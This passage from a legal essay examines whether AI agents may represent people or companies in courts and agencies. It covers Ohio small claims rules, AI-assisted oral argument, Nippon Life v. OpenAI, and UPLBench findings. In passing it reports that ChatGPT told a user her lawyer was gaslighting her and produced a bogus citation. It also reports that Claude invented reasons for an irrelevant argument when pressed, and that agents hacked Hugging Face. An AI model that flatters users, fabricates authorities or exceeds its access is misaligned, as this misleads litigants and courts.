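| Argue that the company should win | No | No | No |
| Object to the magistrate's decision | Probably not | No | Probably not |
| File and argue an appeal | No | No | No |

The AI agent cannot do any of these things alone because the statute names only officers and salaried employees, and neither the agent nor the firm that supplies it is one. The agent can still prepare the form for Keller, but whether the firm would then be practising law is a separate question.

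An advisory opinion from the Supreme Court of Ohio's Board on the Unauthorized Practice of Law, *Nonattorneys Prosecuting Delinquent Tax Claims in a Small Claims Court* (2022), suggests what else Keller may do. In the board's view, city employees who sue for unpaid taxes may meet the taxpayer before the hearing, ask for a postponement, a judgment or a dismissal, and start garnishment, which takes the money from the debtor's wages or bank account. The opinion is not binding and relies partly on tax statutes, but it also relies on *Pearlman*, so it probably applies to a company officer too.

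At the hearing, Keller is the company's witness. She can say that Harbor Cycles paid $4,800 in May and received no wheels, and she can take these facts from the agent's notes if she knows them to be true. O'Connor's condition that the employer must write the list itself is harder to meet, because the AI agent wrote the notes. If the agent is Keller's tool, its notes are arguably the company's own, but a magistrate might regard them as the software firm's work.

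Keller cannot use the agent's argument at the hearing. The statute restricts what the company does there, whether she, a friend or a program wrote the argument. For the same reason, she cannot read out a list of questions for the supplier's witness.

In a simple case this matters little, because a magistrate who hears that the company paid and got nothing can work out the rest. It would matter more if the supplier produced a delivery receipt. Keller could testify that nothing arrived, but she could not question the supplier's witness about who signed for the wheels. If the supplier brought a lawyer, the lawyer could cross-examine Keller.

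According to Cleveland Municipal Court's *Pro Se Litigants in Small Claims Court*, the magistrate then mails a decision to the parties, and the loser has 14 days to file a written objection with specific reasons. The loser can go to the court of appeals only after the municipal court has overruled the objection. Keller might be able to correct a plain factual error, such as a wrong amount. An objection that explains why the magistrate reached the wrong result looks like argument, which would be a lawyer's job under the workers' compensation list.

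A company's owner clearly needs a lawyer to represent it on appeal. In *Valentine v. Stephen* (2024), Thomas Valentine had sued a customer for defamation over a negative review of a smartphone. He sued in his own name in small claims court, and the case later moved to the municipal court's regular docket. The municipal court decided that the claim belonged to Genuine Goods, LLC, whose only member was Valentine, and dismissed it. Valentine appealed without a lawyer. The customer, who also had no lawyer, wrote to the Ohio Court of Appeals to object.

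In an opinion by Judge Hanni, the court dismissed the appeal because Valentine could not conduct it for his company. The court also refused to consider his arguments against dismissal, since making them was advocacy too. This was rather circular, because Valentine argued that he was the party himself, and the court assumed he was wrong by treating him as the company's representative. Keller cannot make the same complaint, because Harbor Cycles is plainly the party and its name is on the notice of appeal.

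### Who may speak in the U.S. Supreme Court

The U.S. Supreme Court is stricter than the lower courts, even with individuals who represent themselves. Under Rule 9 of the *Rules of the Supreme Court of the United States* (2026), people without a lawyer may file their own papers, but Rule 28.8 reserves oral argument for members of the Court's bar. If the justices take the case, someone who wrote their own petition must find a lawyer to argue it.

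To join that bar, a lawyer must have been admitted to practice in the highest court of a state or territory for three years, with a clean disciplinary record throughout. The lawyer also needs two sponsors who are already members and must swear an oath. The Court can let a newer or foreign lawyer argue a single case, but it has no such procedure for people who are not lawyers.

Rule 28.8 is fairly recent. The Court described it as codifying a "long-standing practice", according to a July 2013 Associated Press report, CBS News' *New Rule*. Nobody without a law licence had argued before the Court for more than three decades, though several people had asked to. The last to do so was Sam Sloan. The New Republic objected that the Court had abolished an old American privilege that seemed to have caused no significant difficulty.

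Three decades without such an argument are weak evidence either way, because the Court was turning people down. Still, speaking differs from filing in a practical way. The justices can put a poor brief aside and read a better one, but at a hearing each side normally gets half an hour and one advocate, so a poor advocate uses up that side's only chance to speak.

Rule 28.8 plainly bars an AI agent from arguing at the podium. It is less clear whether the rule allows a member of the bar to repeat an AI agent's answers. Rule 28.1 discourages reading from "a prepared text", but a reply generated a moment after the question is not quite a prepared text.

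### Attempts to bring AI into oral argument

DoNotPay, a company that called its product a "robot lawyer", tried to arrange this kind of hearing in January 2023. As the Supreme Court advocate Adam Unikowsky recounts in *Automating oral argument*, it offered $1,000,000 to any lawyer or person with a case before the Supreme Court who would wear AirPods and repeat exactly what its software told them to say. Rule 28.8 did not exclude a member of the Court's bar who accepted, but anyone else would have needed a lawyer to present the argument.

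On 26 March 2025, in *Dewald v. MassMutual Metro*, a man representing himself in a New York appeals court tried to have a human-looking, AI-generated avatar present his argument. The judges had allowed him to submit a pre-recorded argument, according to the New York State Bar Association's *Pro Se Advocacy in the AI Era*. They stopped the video within seconds and told him to argue the case himself, as Graebe describes in *AI in the Courtroom*, a blog post for a malpractice insurer. Pierga (2026), in *GPT, Esquire*, adds that they reprimanded him for not telling them beforehand that he would use AI.

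The episode is little evidence of whether a court would accept an avatar if someone asked first. The man had permission for a recording, and the judges' main complaint was that he had misled them about who was in it. The judges might have accepted the words if he had read them out himself.

A federal judge in Illinois has barred lawyers from reading out an AI's answers in her courtroom. In November 2026, Judge Nancy Rosenstengel held a hearing in *Huffman v. U.S. Steel Corp.*, a workplace disability case. The plaintiff's lawyer, Tom Applewhite, kept pausing after her questions to type on his phone, then largely read his answers from the screen. According to the order, quoted in *Lawyer Caught Reading AI Answers Off His Phone* (Wilkins, 2026), he first said he was "just writing notes" into a system that found passages in the case record, then admitted he was using AI when the judge asked.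 She told him to argue the case himself, but he carried on.

In her order of 30 November, Rosenstengel described Applewhite as "almost entirely dependent" on AI to address the court. She saw no sign that he had checked whether the answers were accurate or served his client's interests. She did not punish him, but she changed her guidelines to ban lawyers and self-represented litigants from using AI when presenting an argument or during a trial. Applewhite said he had used AI responsibly, as Davis (2026) reports in *Federal judge says no to lawyers using chatbots in courtroom*.

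Applewhite had his client's authority to speak, and his licence gave him the court's permission. The judge still objected, because a licence certifies the holder's own judgment, and Applewhite did not seem to be using his. This is a problem for any scheme in which an AI agent argues through a licensed human, because the human has to decide what to say, which is difficult in the few seconds before an answer is due.

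Applying the ban to self-represented litigants goes further than the facts of the case required. A lawyer who reads out a chatbot's answers withholds the skill that the client is paying for, but a person without a lawyer may lack that skill and be unable to answer without the chatbot.

Rosenstengel also used a footnote to ask "any AI agent reading this order" to warn its users about the ban, according to Radar Digital's *US judge bans AI in hearings and warns chatbots* (2026). In Reason's *Judge's Opinion Gives Instructions to "Any AI Agent Reading This Order"* (2026), the law professor Eugene Volokh thought it unclear whether the footnote would affect any program. A warning might reach a litigant whose software looks up the judge's orders before a hearing, but it is no substitute for a ban that the judge can enforce against a person.

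Courts disagree about which stage of a case needs protecting. In the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Ohio, the *Court's Standing Order on the Use of Generative AI* bans lawyers and self-represented parties from using AI to prepare any filing, though it exempts ordinary search engines. If Keller were suing personally, she could use an AI agent to draft her papers under Rosenstengel's new guideline but not under the Ohio order.

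### Unikowsky's experiment

Whether AI can argue a case well is a separate question from whether the rules allow it to. Unikowsky tested AI's ability in 2025 using a case he had argued himself, *Williams v. Reed*. The case was about whether a state can make people finish an administrative process before they sue over their federal civil rights. He gave Claude Opus 4, an Anthropic model, the briefs, the main precedents and a few tips on Supreme Court advocacy, then asked it the questions the justices had asked him.

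He also made an audio version. Software from ElevenLabs read Claude's answers in a synthetic voice based on his own, and he spliced them into the official recording between the justices' real questions. He tidied the transcript and the audio, and left out a couple of questions that made no sense after Claude's answers.

Unikowsky judged the result "outstanding". Claude's answers were clear and responsive, showed thorough knowledge of the case record, and included several clever arguments that had not occurred to him. A few answers missed the point of the question, which he pointed out also happens to people. He concluded that a robot lawyer would be an above-average Supreme Court advocate and that courts should allow one.

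To test Claude's speed, he also asked it for three ways in which the Twenty-First Amendment, which ended Prohibition, supported his side, although the amendment has nothing to do with the case. Claude's first response was reluctant, but it produced three reasons when he insisted. He doubted that he could have done better in six hours. The answer was quick, but an advocate who can find reasons for any position does not obviously help the court. A good lawyer might have told the justices that the amendment was irrelevant.

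The experiment shows that the model could give fluent, well-informed answers to hard questions. It is weaker evidence that the model could handle a real hearing, because the justices had asked their questions in response to a human's answers, and nobody pressed Claude on its own. Unikowsky dropped the questions where the two conversations had diverged, but following a conversation wherever the judges take it is much of the skill of oral argument. Unikowsky alone assessed the answers, he tested only one case, and the public transcript may have been in the model's training data.

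Researchers could easily close some of these gaps by having retired judges question a model live without knowing whether a human or a machine was answering. Models have also improved a good deal since, so an argument against AI advocates that depends on their being inarticulate is unlikely to last.

### Whether courts should let AI argue

Unikowsky's best argument is about people who have no lawyer or a bad one. Pierga reports that self-represented litigants accounted for half of new cases in the federal appeals courts in 2025. Many of them would do better with an AI agent's answers than with their own. Unikowsky adds that if both sides used AI, the advocates would be about equally good and judges could concentrate on the law. That assumes both sides would have similar software, which seems plausible at first but less so if wealthy clients start paying for better systems.

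He also argues from autonomy that because courts let people choose their own lawyers and run their own defence, even badly, they should let people choose AI. This works for a woman who hears an answer through an earpiece and decides to repeat it, since she is arguably still speaking for herself. But if she sits down and lets a laptop answer, the laptop has taken her place, which the judges in *Drake* refused to allow. The argument does not help companies, which have no right to represent themselves.

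Critics of AI usually object first that it invents cases. Unikowsky replies that this risk is smaller at oral argument, because an advocate is supposed to discuss what is already in the briefs. He also thinks the overall risk is low, since briefs usually matter more than the hearing. Both points are reasonable for an appeal, but they don't apply to a small claims hearing, where there may be no briefs and the magistrate decides based on what the parties say and bring that day.

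Speed is a bigger problem for Unikowsky's argument. He counts it as an advantage that AI can answer within two or three seconds, but that leaves nobody time to check the answer. Judges also ask questions to find out what a side is prepared to give up. An advocate may have to concede one point to save the rest, and the client bears the consequences. A human lawyer also makes such choices without consulting the client, but the client chose the lawyer, and the court can discipline the lawyer. Unikowsky suggests that nervous judges could require a human to attend alongside the computer. This would help if the human were ready to interrupt and correct it, but Applewhite did not do so even after a judge had told him to stop relying on AI.

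One reader of Unikowsky's post asked whether the experiment was an argument against hearings. If a chatbot can answer so well from the papers, judges could question one in their own offices and save everyone the time. Unlike a judge's chatbot, though, an advocate can make commitments on a party's behalf, so it matters who authorised the advocate and who will answer for a mistake.

Unikowsky ends by proposing a pilot in which a court would let only self-represented litigants use AI at oral argument. The court could require them to instruct the software to cite only cases that appear in the briefs. This is a sensible place to start, because these litigants would otherwise struggle alone, and judges could see whether the hearings improved. The pilot would not help Harbor Cycles, because Keller may not argue the company's appeal even without AI.

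## Whether software can practise law

Most of the AI agent's work for Harbor Cycles happens outside the courtroom. The agent tells Ruth Keller where to sue, fills in the claim form and later drafts an appeal brief. UPL laws cover this kind of work when one person does it for another, so the firm that supplies the agent needs to know whether those laws also cover a program.

### What counts as practising law

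Each American state writes its own definition of practising law. Illinois has a broad one from 1933, which the insurer Nippon Life (2026) quotes in a complaint against OpenAI. It covers preparing court papers, managing cases before judges, drafting "legal instruments of all kinds" and "all advice to clients" in matters connected with the law. Read literally, it would cover an accountant who tells a client which expenses are deductible. Ohio's definition is also broad, but the judges in *Pearlman* made an exception for small claims forms. Texas exempts much legal software by statute.

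The scope has also changed over time. Kalish (2026), in *Nippon Life v. OpenAI and the Future of AI Legal Work*, recounts that an 1842 New Hampshire statute let every citizen over 21 practise law, and that Indiana's 1851 constitution did the same for every voter. Early restrictions applied mainly to people who acted for others in court. In 1841, for example, the Illinois Supreme Court rejected a brief because the plaintiff's agent, who had signed it, had no licence. Later in the century, the practice of law spread to business deals and paperwork, and companies began to compete with lawyers.

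Most states now separate legal information from legal advice. Escher, Elliott and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Chatbots for Incursion into Professional Legal Practice*, describe the usual boundary: anyone may explain the law in general, but only a licensed lawyer may apply it to a particular person's situation. UPL laws also cover drafting and representation. The AI agent could produce all of these sentences for Keller:

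- Legal information states the law for anybody: "Ohio's small claims courts hear claims of up to $6,000."
- Legal advice applies it to one person's facts: "You should sue the wheel supplier in small claims court, because Harbor Cycles made the contract itself."
- Drafting for another means writing a document for that person to use: "Harbor Cycles paid the defendant $4,800 in May and never received the wheels."
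- Representation means dealing with the court or the other side on a principal's behalf: "Harbor Cycles will drop its claim if you refund $4,500 by Friday."

A chatbot can move from information to advice in a single reply. It gives information when it explains that the loser has 14 days to object to a magistrate's decision. If Keller then gives the date of the decision in her case and asks whether she is too late, the answer is arguably advice, although the program has only counted the days.

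Drafting court papers for a customer can be unlawful even when the customer files them. In an Ohio case that Escher and colleagues summarise, a company wrote a court paper for a couple facing foreclosure and told them to file it themselves. The company accepted a court order that barred it from doing this again and required it to refund its fee. The software firm has a similar arrangement with Keller, except that a program writes the papers.

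### The program, its maker or its user

Statutes on the unauthorised practice of law usually forbid a "person" to practise law without a licence. The program is the least likely to count as that person, because it is not a person under the Restatement, no court would admit it to the bar, and it cannot pay a fine or go to jail.

UPL laws allow a user to work on her own case with the program, because she is representing herself. If she runs it for somebody else, she is in the same position as Coleman, the Ohioan who filed complaints for a customer. If Keller's neighbour used a chatbot to write court papers for her, he would be the one practising law without a licence, and it would hardly help him that the chatbot had chosen the words.

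The company that makes or sells the program is a person for most legal purposes, though the U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *Rowland* shows that a statute can use "person" to mean only human beings. The harder question is whether the company practises law by selling a product that does legal work.

In 1999 a federal judge in Texas decided that software could practise law, and banned the sale of Quicken Family Lawyer in the state. The program, published by Parsons Technology, asked users questions and produced wills, leases and other documents from their answers. The state's committee on unauthorised practice had sued Parsons, which argued that practising law requires a personal relationship with a client, and that a publisher has no such relationship with people who buy its software. The judge found no such requirement in the Texas statute, which covered services that need legal skill, such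 as preparing a will. He also thought the program did more than a book of blank forms, because it adapted the documents to each user.

The ban lasted a few months. The Texas legislature amended the statute so that publishing or selling software is not the practice of law if the product clearly states that it is no substitute for a lawyer's advice. The appeals court then set the ban aside. Escher and colleagues write that the court that imposed the ban found that the software practised law, but the publisher was the defendant and the party the ban restrained.

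A disclaimer is an odd solution, because it does not improve the will. A similar disclaimer did not protect Telford in Ohio. The Texas exemption would probably cover a company that sells a chatbot with the required disclaimer. It is less likely to cover a company whose AI agent files papers and negotiates for users, since the statute exempts selling a product but does not mention acting for the buyer.

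Software companies sometimes rely on *Lola v. Skadden*, a 2015 decision of the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court for New York. David Lola, a lawyer who reviewed documents for a large law firm, sued for overtime pay, which federal law does not guarantee to people who practise law. He said he had only searched for terms and sorted documents into categories that other people had chosen. The judges held that practising law takes at least some independent legal judgment. They let his suit continue because, on his account, he had used none and a machine could have done the job.

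The decision was based on the lack of judgment in Lola's work, and the judges mentioned a machine to show how little judgment the work required. It does not follow that whatever a machine can do falls outside the practice of law. The judges were also interpreting North Carolina law in a non-precedential decision, and had to assume that Lola's description was accurate. If the test were what machines can do, the practice of law would shrink as models improved, and Unikowsky's experiment suggests that it might already exclude arguing an appeal.

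### Nippon Life v. OpenAI

The most direct test so far is the suit Nippon Life filed against OpenAI in a Chicago federal court in March 2026. It concerns the help ChatGPT gave Graciela Dela Torre, who had disability insurance with Nippon Life through her employer. The account below comes from the insurer's complaint, and no court has yet tested it.

Nippon Life approved Dela Torre's claim for carpal tunnel syndrome and tennis elbow in 2019 and stopped paying in November 2021. She sued, and in January 2024 she settled, giving up every claim connected with the policy in return for a payment. The court dismissed her case "with prejudice", meaning she could not bring it again.

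A year later she told her lawyer she wanted to reopen the case, and he replied that it was impossible. She uploaded his reply to ChatGPT and asked whether he was gaslighting her. ChatGPT answered that he was, and she fired him. ChatGPT then drafted a motion to reopen the case on the grounds that the lawyer had pressured her into signing a blank signature page and that she had learned of some of the terms only afterwards. She filed it in her own name, followed by 21 more motions, a subpoena and eight notices and statements.

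The judge refused to reopen the case in February 2025, because Dela Torre's "second thoughts" about the settlement were not a valid reason. By then she had sued two other companies, and in March she added Nippon Life to that suit. The insurer counts 44 motions and similar papers in the second case, plus 14 requests that the judge accept facts without proof. One filing's citation for *Carr v. Gateway, Inc.* leads to two unrelated employment cases. ChatGPT produced the same citation and a summary when the insurer's side asked it about *Carr*. Some of the filings also have the small scales-of-justice icons that ChatGPT puts beside its headings.

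Nippon Life says all this cost it about $300,000. It wants that money back, $10 million in punitive damages and an order to stop OpenAI practising law in Illinois. It also accuses OpenAI of inducing Dela Torre to break the settlement and of helping her abuse the court process. The dates in the complaint weaken the inducement claim, because she wrote to her lawyer about reopening the case on 3 January 2025 and, by the insurer's account, began using ChatGPT for legal help on about 7 January.

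Nippon Life bases its claim of unauthorised practice of law on the Illinois Attorney Act, under which "no person" may practise as a lawyer without a licence. Anyone who does so, "directly or indirectly", is guilty of contempt of court. Illinois also has the Corporation Practice of Law Prohibition Act of 1917, which bans corporations from providing legal services to customers. Kalish calls the 1917 statute "the obvious fit", but Nippon Life did not plead it. A claim under it would avoid the question of whether ChatGPT is a person, since OpenAI is plainly a corporation. OpenAI could argue that the Attorney Act does not cover companies, because the legislature would otherwise not have needed the 1917 statute.

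In May 2026, OpenAI asked the judge to dismiss the suit. According to RTÉ's *OpenAI says ChatGPT is not a lawyer, asks to dismiss lawsuit*, it argued that ChatGPT "is not a person" and does not use "any degree of legal knowledge or skill". It called ChatGPT a research aid that Dela Torre was entitled to use in representing herself, and said the judge in her own cases should decide whether her arguments were proper. OpenAI also pointed out that users agree not to treat ChatGPT's answers as a substitute for professional advice. Law360's *Nippon Life Insurance Company of America v. OpenAI Foundation et al* (2026) summarises the motion as arguing that complaints about misuse should be directed at users.

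Nippon Life replied that it was suing OpenAI, not ChatGPT, and that under product liability law a manufacturer is responsible for its tool. Nippon Life seems to have the better argument on the word "person", because a program's lack of legal personality does not excuse the company that offers it to the public.

OpenAI's point about self-representation is more serious, but it protects Dela Torre better than it protects OpenAI. Telford's customers were also free to represent themselves, and the Supreme Court of Ohio still held that he had practised law by advising them. OpenAI therefore has to show that it is more like the publisher of a law book than Telford. A law book gives every reader the same text, whereas ChatGPT allegedly read a letter Dela Torre's lawyer had sent her and wrote a motion about her settlement. The Texas judge relied on the same difference when he distinguished Quicken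 Family Lawyer from a book of forms.

The two sides also disagree about whether ChatGPT can know or intend anything. OpenAI says ChatGPT predicts words and so cannot knowingly induce a breach of contract. Nippon Life answers that OpenAI showed the necessary intent in how it trained the model, and knew about the chats because it monitors them. Nippon Life cites Gervais and Nay's work on AI agents that persist and adapt in ways the law treats as signs of intent. It also quotes OpenAI's report on AI agents that hacked the company Hugging Face, in which OpenAI called the agents "hyperfocused" on their goal.

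This argument matters mainly to the other two claims, because the part of the Attorney Act that Nippon Life quotes does not mention intent. The insurer's evidence is also rather thin, since software that scans conversations for abuse does not show that anybody at OpenAI knew about one woman's settlement. Kalish accuses OpenAI of wanting to "have its cake and eat it too" by praising ChatGPT's usefulness in legal work while denying that it can give legal advice. That is a little unfair, since a calculator is useful for tax returns without understanding tax. But it is hard to accept that a program uses no legal skill when it drafts a motion under the relevant procedural rule.

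Stanford Law School's *Designed to Cross* treats the dispute as a product liability case. It argues that the flaw was in what OpenAI built ChatGPT to do, and that neither accuracy nor a disclaimer would have corrected it. In its view, developers should design systems that can only provide legal information.

The judge had not ruled on OpenAI's motion when Kalish wrote on 9 October 2026. A ruling for Nippon Life at this stage would only allow the case to continue.

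### How often chatbots give legal advice

Dela Torre is one of many litigants using AI. Kalish cites two studies that detected AI writing in more than 18 percent of filings by people without lawyers. Escher and colleagues built UPLBench to test how often chatbots do work that courts reserve for lawyers. Its tests are based on 65 court cases about unauthorised practice from 33 state and federal forums, involving immigration, bankruptcy, personal injury, foreclosure and family law.

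The researchers turned each case into a short description of someone's problem and three requests for the kind of help that the court had called unauthorised practice. In an example based on the Ohio foreclosure case, a husband explains that he and his wife are behind on their mortgage. He asks the chatbot which documents to file, asks it to write them, and then asks which legal authorities to cite. The researchers changed names, dates and sums of money because some chatbots had recognised the original cases in early tests.

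They put these requests to 23 models released between 2023 and 2026, with and without the user's location, and repeated each conversation three times. They classed 58.4 percent of the 26,910 responses as unauthorised practice. The rate ranged from 20.3 percent for Meta's Llama 3.3 70B to 88.5 percent for DeepSeek R1.

OpenAI's models had the highest average of any company in the test, 76.1 percent. According to Nippon Life's complaint, OpenAI changed its terms in October 2025 to prohibit people from using ChatGPT for tailored legal advice. Two of the three OpenAI models tested came out after that change, so the new terms do not seem to have stopped the models from giving such advice.

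Newer models gave more legal advice than older ones. If release date made no difference, a trend this strong would appear by chance about 0.4 percent of the time. But the older models in the sample are mostly small ones that anyone can download, while the newer ones include the best models the companies sell. Some of the trend may therefore come from size and ability rather than a change in policy.

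Escher and colleagues also report that newer models refer users to lawyers less often, but the evidence for this is weak because chance alone would produce such a decline about 8 percent of the time. Overall, 81 percent of responses recommended a lawyer or legal aid group, sometimes only as a mild suggestion. There is stronger evidence that referrals became less common within a conversation. In 22 of the 23 models, they fell between the first reply and the second, typically by about 13 percentage points.

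A comparison of two Anthropic models suggests that company policy affects how often a model gives legal advice. Anthropic publishes a "constitution", a document about how its Claude models should behave. In the 2023 version, Anthropic told Claude to avoid appearing to give specific legal advice and to suggest a lawyer instead. It dropped that instruction in January 2026. Claude Fable 5, released later that year, gave legal advice 35.6 percentage points more often than Claude Haiku 4.5, released in 2025. However, Fable was also Anthropic's top paid model and Haiku its free one, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of the policy.

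#### How reliable the labels are

The 26,910 responses were too many to read by hand, so the researchers had another AI model, Qwen3.8-27B, label them using written criteria for each case. To check the model's labels, two of the researchers, one with a law degree and the other with a year of law school, separately labelled 102 responses. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two labellers agree no more than chance would predict and 1 when they always agree. Kappa was 0.78 between the two researchers, and 0.62 and 0.59 between the model and each of them. The automated labels are therefore less reliable than the human ones, though probably good enough to support the broad finding.

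The criteria matter more than the labelling errors. In the foreclosure example, a response counts as unauthorised practice if it supplies a template or cites any specific legal authority in support of the user's claims. A public library does much the same when it lends a book of legal forms. The benchmark also draws on cases in which judges found a violation, so it leaves out decisions like *Pearlman*, where they allowed the work. Escher and colleagues acknowledge that judges might treat software differently from the people in the original cases. The 58.4 percent figure measures how often chatbots do things that some court has punished a person for doing, not the share of answers that break the law.

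The researchers wrote the requests themselves, and real users would phrase theirs differently. They also tested the commercial models through an API, where they can behave differently than in the ordinary apps.

#### What the lawyers found

Four lawyers each read ten of the conversations in their own field, 120 responses in all. They worried less about invented cases than about questions the chatbots failed to ask. A personal injury lawyer noted that chatbots did not ask people about neurological injuries after a car accident, although clients tend to mention only broken bones. Several chatbots told homeowners that bankruptcy would stop a foreclosure sale. A foreclosure lawyer objected that the first step is finding out whether the owner can afford to keep the house or would do better to sell it.

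Some of the advice was dangerous. One model suggested threatening an insurer with a complaint to the state regulator, which the reviewer said lawyers cannot do and which might count as extortion. Another prompted an immigrant for details of any visa overstays and past arrests to fill in a form, although lawyer-client confidentiality does not protect anything said to a chatbot.

These reviews explain why a state might want to restrict chatbots, but four lawyers are a small sample, and they had seen the researchers' labels before giving their opinions. They also judged the chatbots by the standard of a competent lawyer, but many users cannot afford a lawyer and would realistically get no help otherwise. UPLBench did not test whether people do better or worse with a chatbot than without one.

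### The free-speech limit

Legal advice consists of words, and the First Amendment limits how far American governments can regulate speech. The leading dispute involves advice from people rather than software. Upsolve, a nonprofit, wanted to train non-lawyer volunteers to give free advice to New Yorkers sued over debts. The state has a simple form for answering such suits, but many defendants need help with it. One-to-one help from non-lawyers could break New York's laws against the unauthorised practice of law (UPL), so Upsolve and John Udo-Okon, a pastor in the South Bronx, sued the state's Attorney General, Letitia James.

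The outcome depends largely on how strictly judges examine the law. Under strict scrutiny, a state must show that a restriction is narrowly designed to serve a compelling interest, and most restrictions fail. Intermediate scrutiny requires an important interest and a restriction that does not burden much more speech than necessary.

In 2022, Judge Paul Crotty applied strict scrutiny because the law restricted speech based on its content, and he issued an injunction that let the programme go ahead. The Second Circuit vacated the injunction in September 2025 (Keckley, 2025, *2nd Circ. Allows NY AG To Curb Nonprofit's Debtor Coaching*). It agreed that the UPL laws regulate speech but considered them content-neutral, so only intermediate scrutiny applied. According to Bloomberg Law's *Supreme Court Declines to Hear Debt Group's Free Speech Suit* (2026), the judges reasoned that the law targets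 the "purpose, focus, and circumstance" of advice rather than any viewpoint.

Calling the law content-neutral is a little strange, because a volunteer may advise a debtor about budgeting but not about answering a lawsuit, and the only way to tell the two apart is to listen to what the volunteer says. The judges have a stronger case that the law is viewpoint-neutral, since New York forbids unlicensed legal advice whether it is to fight the debt or to pay it.

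The trial court then dismissed the case on 5 March 2026. Upsolve complains in its *Supplemental Brief of Petitioners* (2026) that the court required no evidence from the state. The court reasoned that the law was narrow enough because it bans only unlicensed, one-to-one legal advice. That reasoning is nearly circular, because any ban is narrow if it only has to match its own description. Upsolve cites two other appeals courts that, it says, require evidence to justify licensing rules that suppress speech. One of them, the Seventh Circuit, covers Illinois, so its approach could matter if OpenAI raised a free-speech defence against Nippon Life.

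The U.S. Supreme Court declined to hear Upsolve's case on 30 March 2026. The denial is weak evidence about the merits, because Upsolve had asked the justices to review the loss of its injunction and, after the dismissal, told them that this question appeared to be moot.

A day later the Supreme Court decided *Chiles v. Salazar*. Colorado had banned licensed counsellors from practising "conversion therapy", which tries to change a minor's sexual orientation or gender identity. Kaley Chiles, a counsellor, challenged the ban as it applied to talking with her clients. According to Brantingham, Blodger and colleagues (2026) in *The Supreme Court Update*, the lower courts had treated the law as a rule about professional conduct that affected speech only incidentally, so they used the most lenient test, which requires only that a law have a rational basis. The Supreme Court reversed 8–1, with Justice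 Jackson dissenting.

After *Chiles*, a state will find it harder to defend a ban on spoken advice just by calling the advice professional conduct. New York's position may still survive, because the Second Circuit had already accepted that legal advice is speech and had applied a stricter test than the rational-basis review the lower courts used in *Chiles*. Unlike UPL laws, Colorado's law also favoured one side of an argument by allowing counsellors to support a minor's identity but not to help change it.

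Upsolve's case has since returned to the Second Circuit. Manhattan Institute's *Amicus Brief*, which supports Upsolve, says the main question is whether the state must produce evidence that the volunteers' advice harms anyone. Such evidence may be scarce. Escher and colleagues cite research finding that lawyers file more UPL complaints than consumers do, and that most enforcement officials see few cases of serious injury in a year.

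A state would have better evidence against chatbots, because it could point to the dangerous answers the lawyers found in UPLBench. A chatbot also advises anyone about anything, while Upsolve's trained volunteers would help with a single form. But a company could argue that its chatbot's answers are its own speech, or that users have a right to receive them. *Upsolve* does not settle either argument.

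### Which acts a state can restrict most securely

States have the strongest legal case when they restrict representation. Filing a claim or accepting a settlement changes somebody's legal position, so a state that limits who may do these things is regulating more than words. Courts also control who appears before them, whether in writing or at oral argument. Upsolve's challenge does not threaten that control, since its volunteers wanted only to advise people. An Ohio court could therefore refuse a notice of appeal that an AI agent filed for Harbor Cycles without deciding whether the agent's advice to Keller was protected speech.

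A ban on negotiating outside court is somewhat harder to defend. *Telford* supports a ban on doing so as a business, but much of Telford's work was advising defendants about their cases, which is speech. A ban on drafting is harder still to defend. A state can probably stop a firm from selling custom-made court papers, as Ohio did in the foreclosure case, but the Texas legislature chose to allow software that does something similar. A draft also becomes the litigant's own statement to the court once she has checked and signed it.

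General legal information is lawful from any source. A ban is most open to challenge where it covers individual advice, and if the Second Circuit requires evidence of harm, New York may have to justify its ban one kind of advice at a time. This uncertainty matters because advice is what people most often get from a chatbot. Enforcement would also be difficult, because anyone with suitable hardware can download and run 17 of the 23 models in UPLBench, and no company would then be supplying the answers.

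## Representation without a law licence in tax, benefits, arbitration and payment disputes

A state can stop an AI agent from filing a lawsuit, but most disputes never become lawsuits. A small business is more likely to argue with the tax authorities or its bank than to go to court. Many of the forums that handle such disputes have long accepted lay representatives, who represent others without a law licence. Some forums issue a limited licence to represent others in one kind of matter, while others accept almost anyone the principal chooses.

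Whether an AI agent could qualify often depends on the term the rules use for a representative. Rules that admit only an "individual" exclude both the software and the company that sells it, while rules that admit a "business entity" may allow the company but still exclude the software.

### Patent agents and state law

Registered patent agents prepare patent applications for inventors and argue about them with examiners at the US Patent and Trademark Office. They do not need a law degree, but they need scientific or technical training and good moral character, and they normally have to pass the office's exam. The office can suspend or exclude an agent for misconduct.

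Alexander Sperry was a patent agent in Tampa who had no licence to practise law in Florida. The state bar asked the Florida courts to stop him, and they did. In *Sperry v. Florida* (1963), the U.S. Supreme Court agreed that preparing patent applications for others was the practice of law. But Congress had let the patent office decide who could appear before it, and federal law overrides state law, so Florida could not forbid work that Sperry's federal registration allowed. It could still stop him from doing other legal work.

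The same reasoning could apply to AI agents. If Congress gave a federal agency the power to register AI agents, or the companies that run them, a state could not use its laws on the unauthorised practice of law to bar them from appearing before that agency. An AI agent might then be allowed to argue a patent application in Ohio years before it could argue a rent claim there.

No agency has let an AI system represent anyone before it. The US patent office registers only individuals, and its April 2024 guidance on AI keeps a person responsible for every filing. Patent lawyers and agents may draft with AI and usually don't have to disclose it, but a person must personally sign each document, and an AI system may not have its own filing account. By signing, the person certifies that they have made a reasonable inquiry into the contents, and relying on the software's accuracy does not meet that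 requirement.

The patent office also has its own version of the corporate-representation rule. An inventor may handle her own application, but a company that applies in its own name must use a registered practitioner, who can be a patent agent rather than a lawyer. If Ruth Keller invented a bicycle lock, she could apply for the patent herself, with an AI agent drafting the papers, but a patent agent or patent lawyer would have to handle the application if Harbor Cycles were the applicant.

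### Tax

The Treasury's rules, known as Circular 230, allow lawyers, accountants and enrolled agents to represent taxpayers before the Internal Revenue Service (IRS). Enrolled agents are tax specialists licensed by the IRS. Most qualify by passing a three-part exam, though some former IRS employees qualify through experience. All enrolled agents must pass a background check and keep up their training. The IRS's Office of Professional Responsibility can seek to have lawyers, accountants or enrolled agents censured, suspended or disbarred.

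The official text printed by the government's printing office (GPO, 2011) defines a practitioner as "any individual" in one of the listed groups. In February 2026, the clause on enrolled agents still began "Any individual enrolled as an agent", according to CustomsMobile, a website that reproduces federal regulations. So neither an AI agent nor a software company can enrol.

Keller doesn't need to enrol, because Circular 230 lets an officer or full-time employee represent their own company. In an Ohio small claims court she may only present the facts, but at the IRS she may also argue that the company owes less. She could get that argument from her AI agent, as long as she doesn't submit anything she knows to be false.

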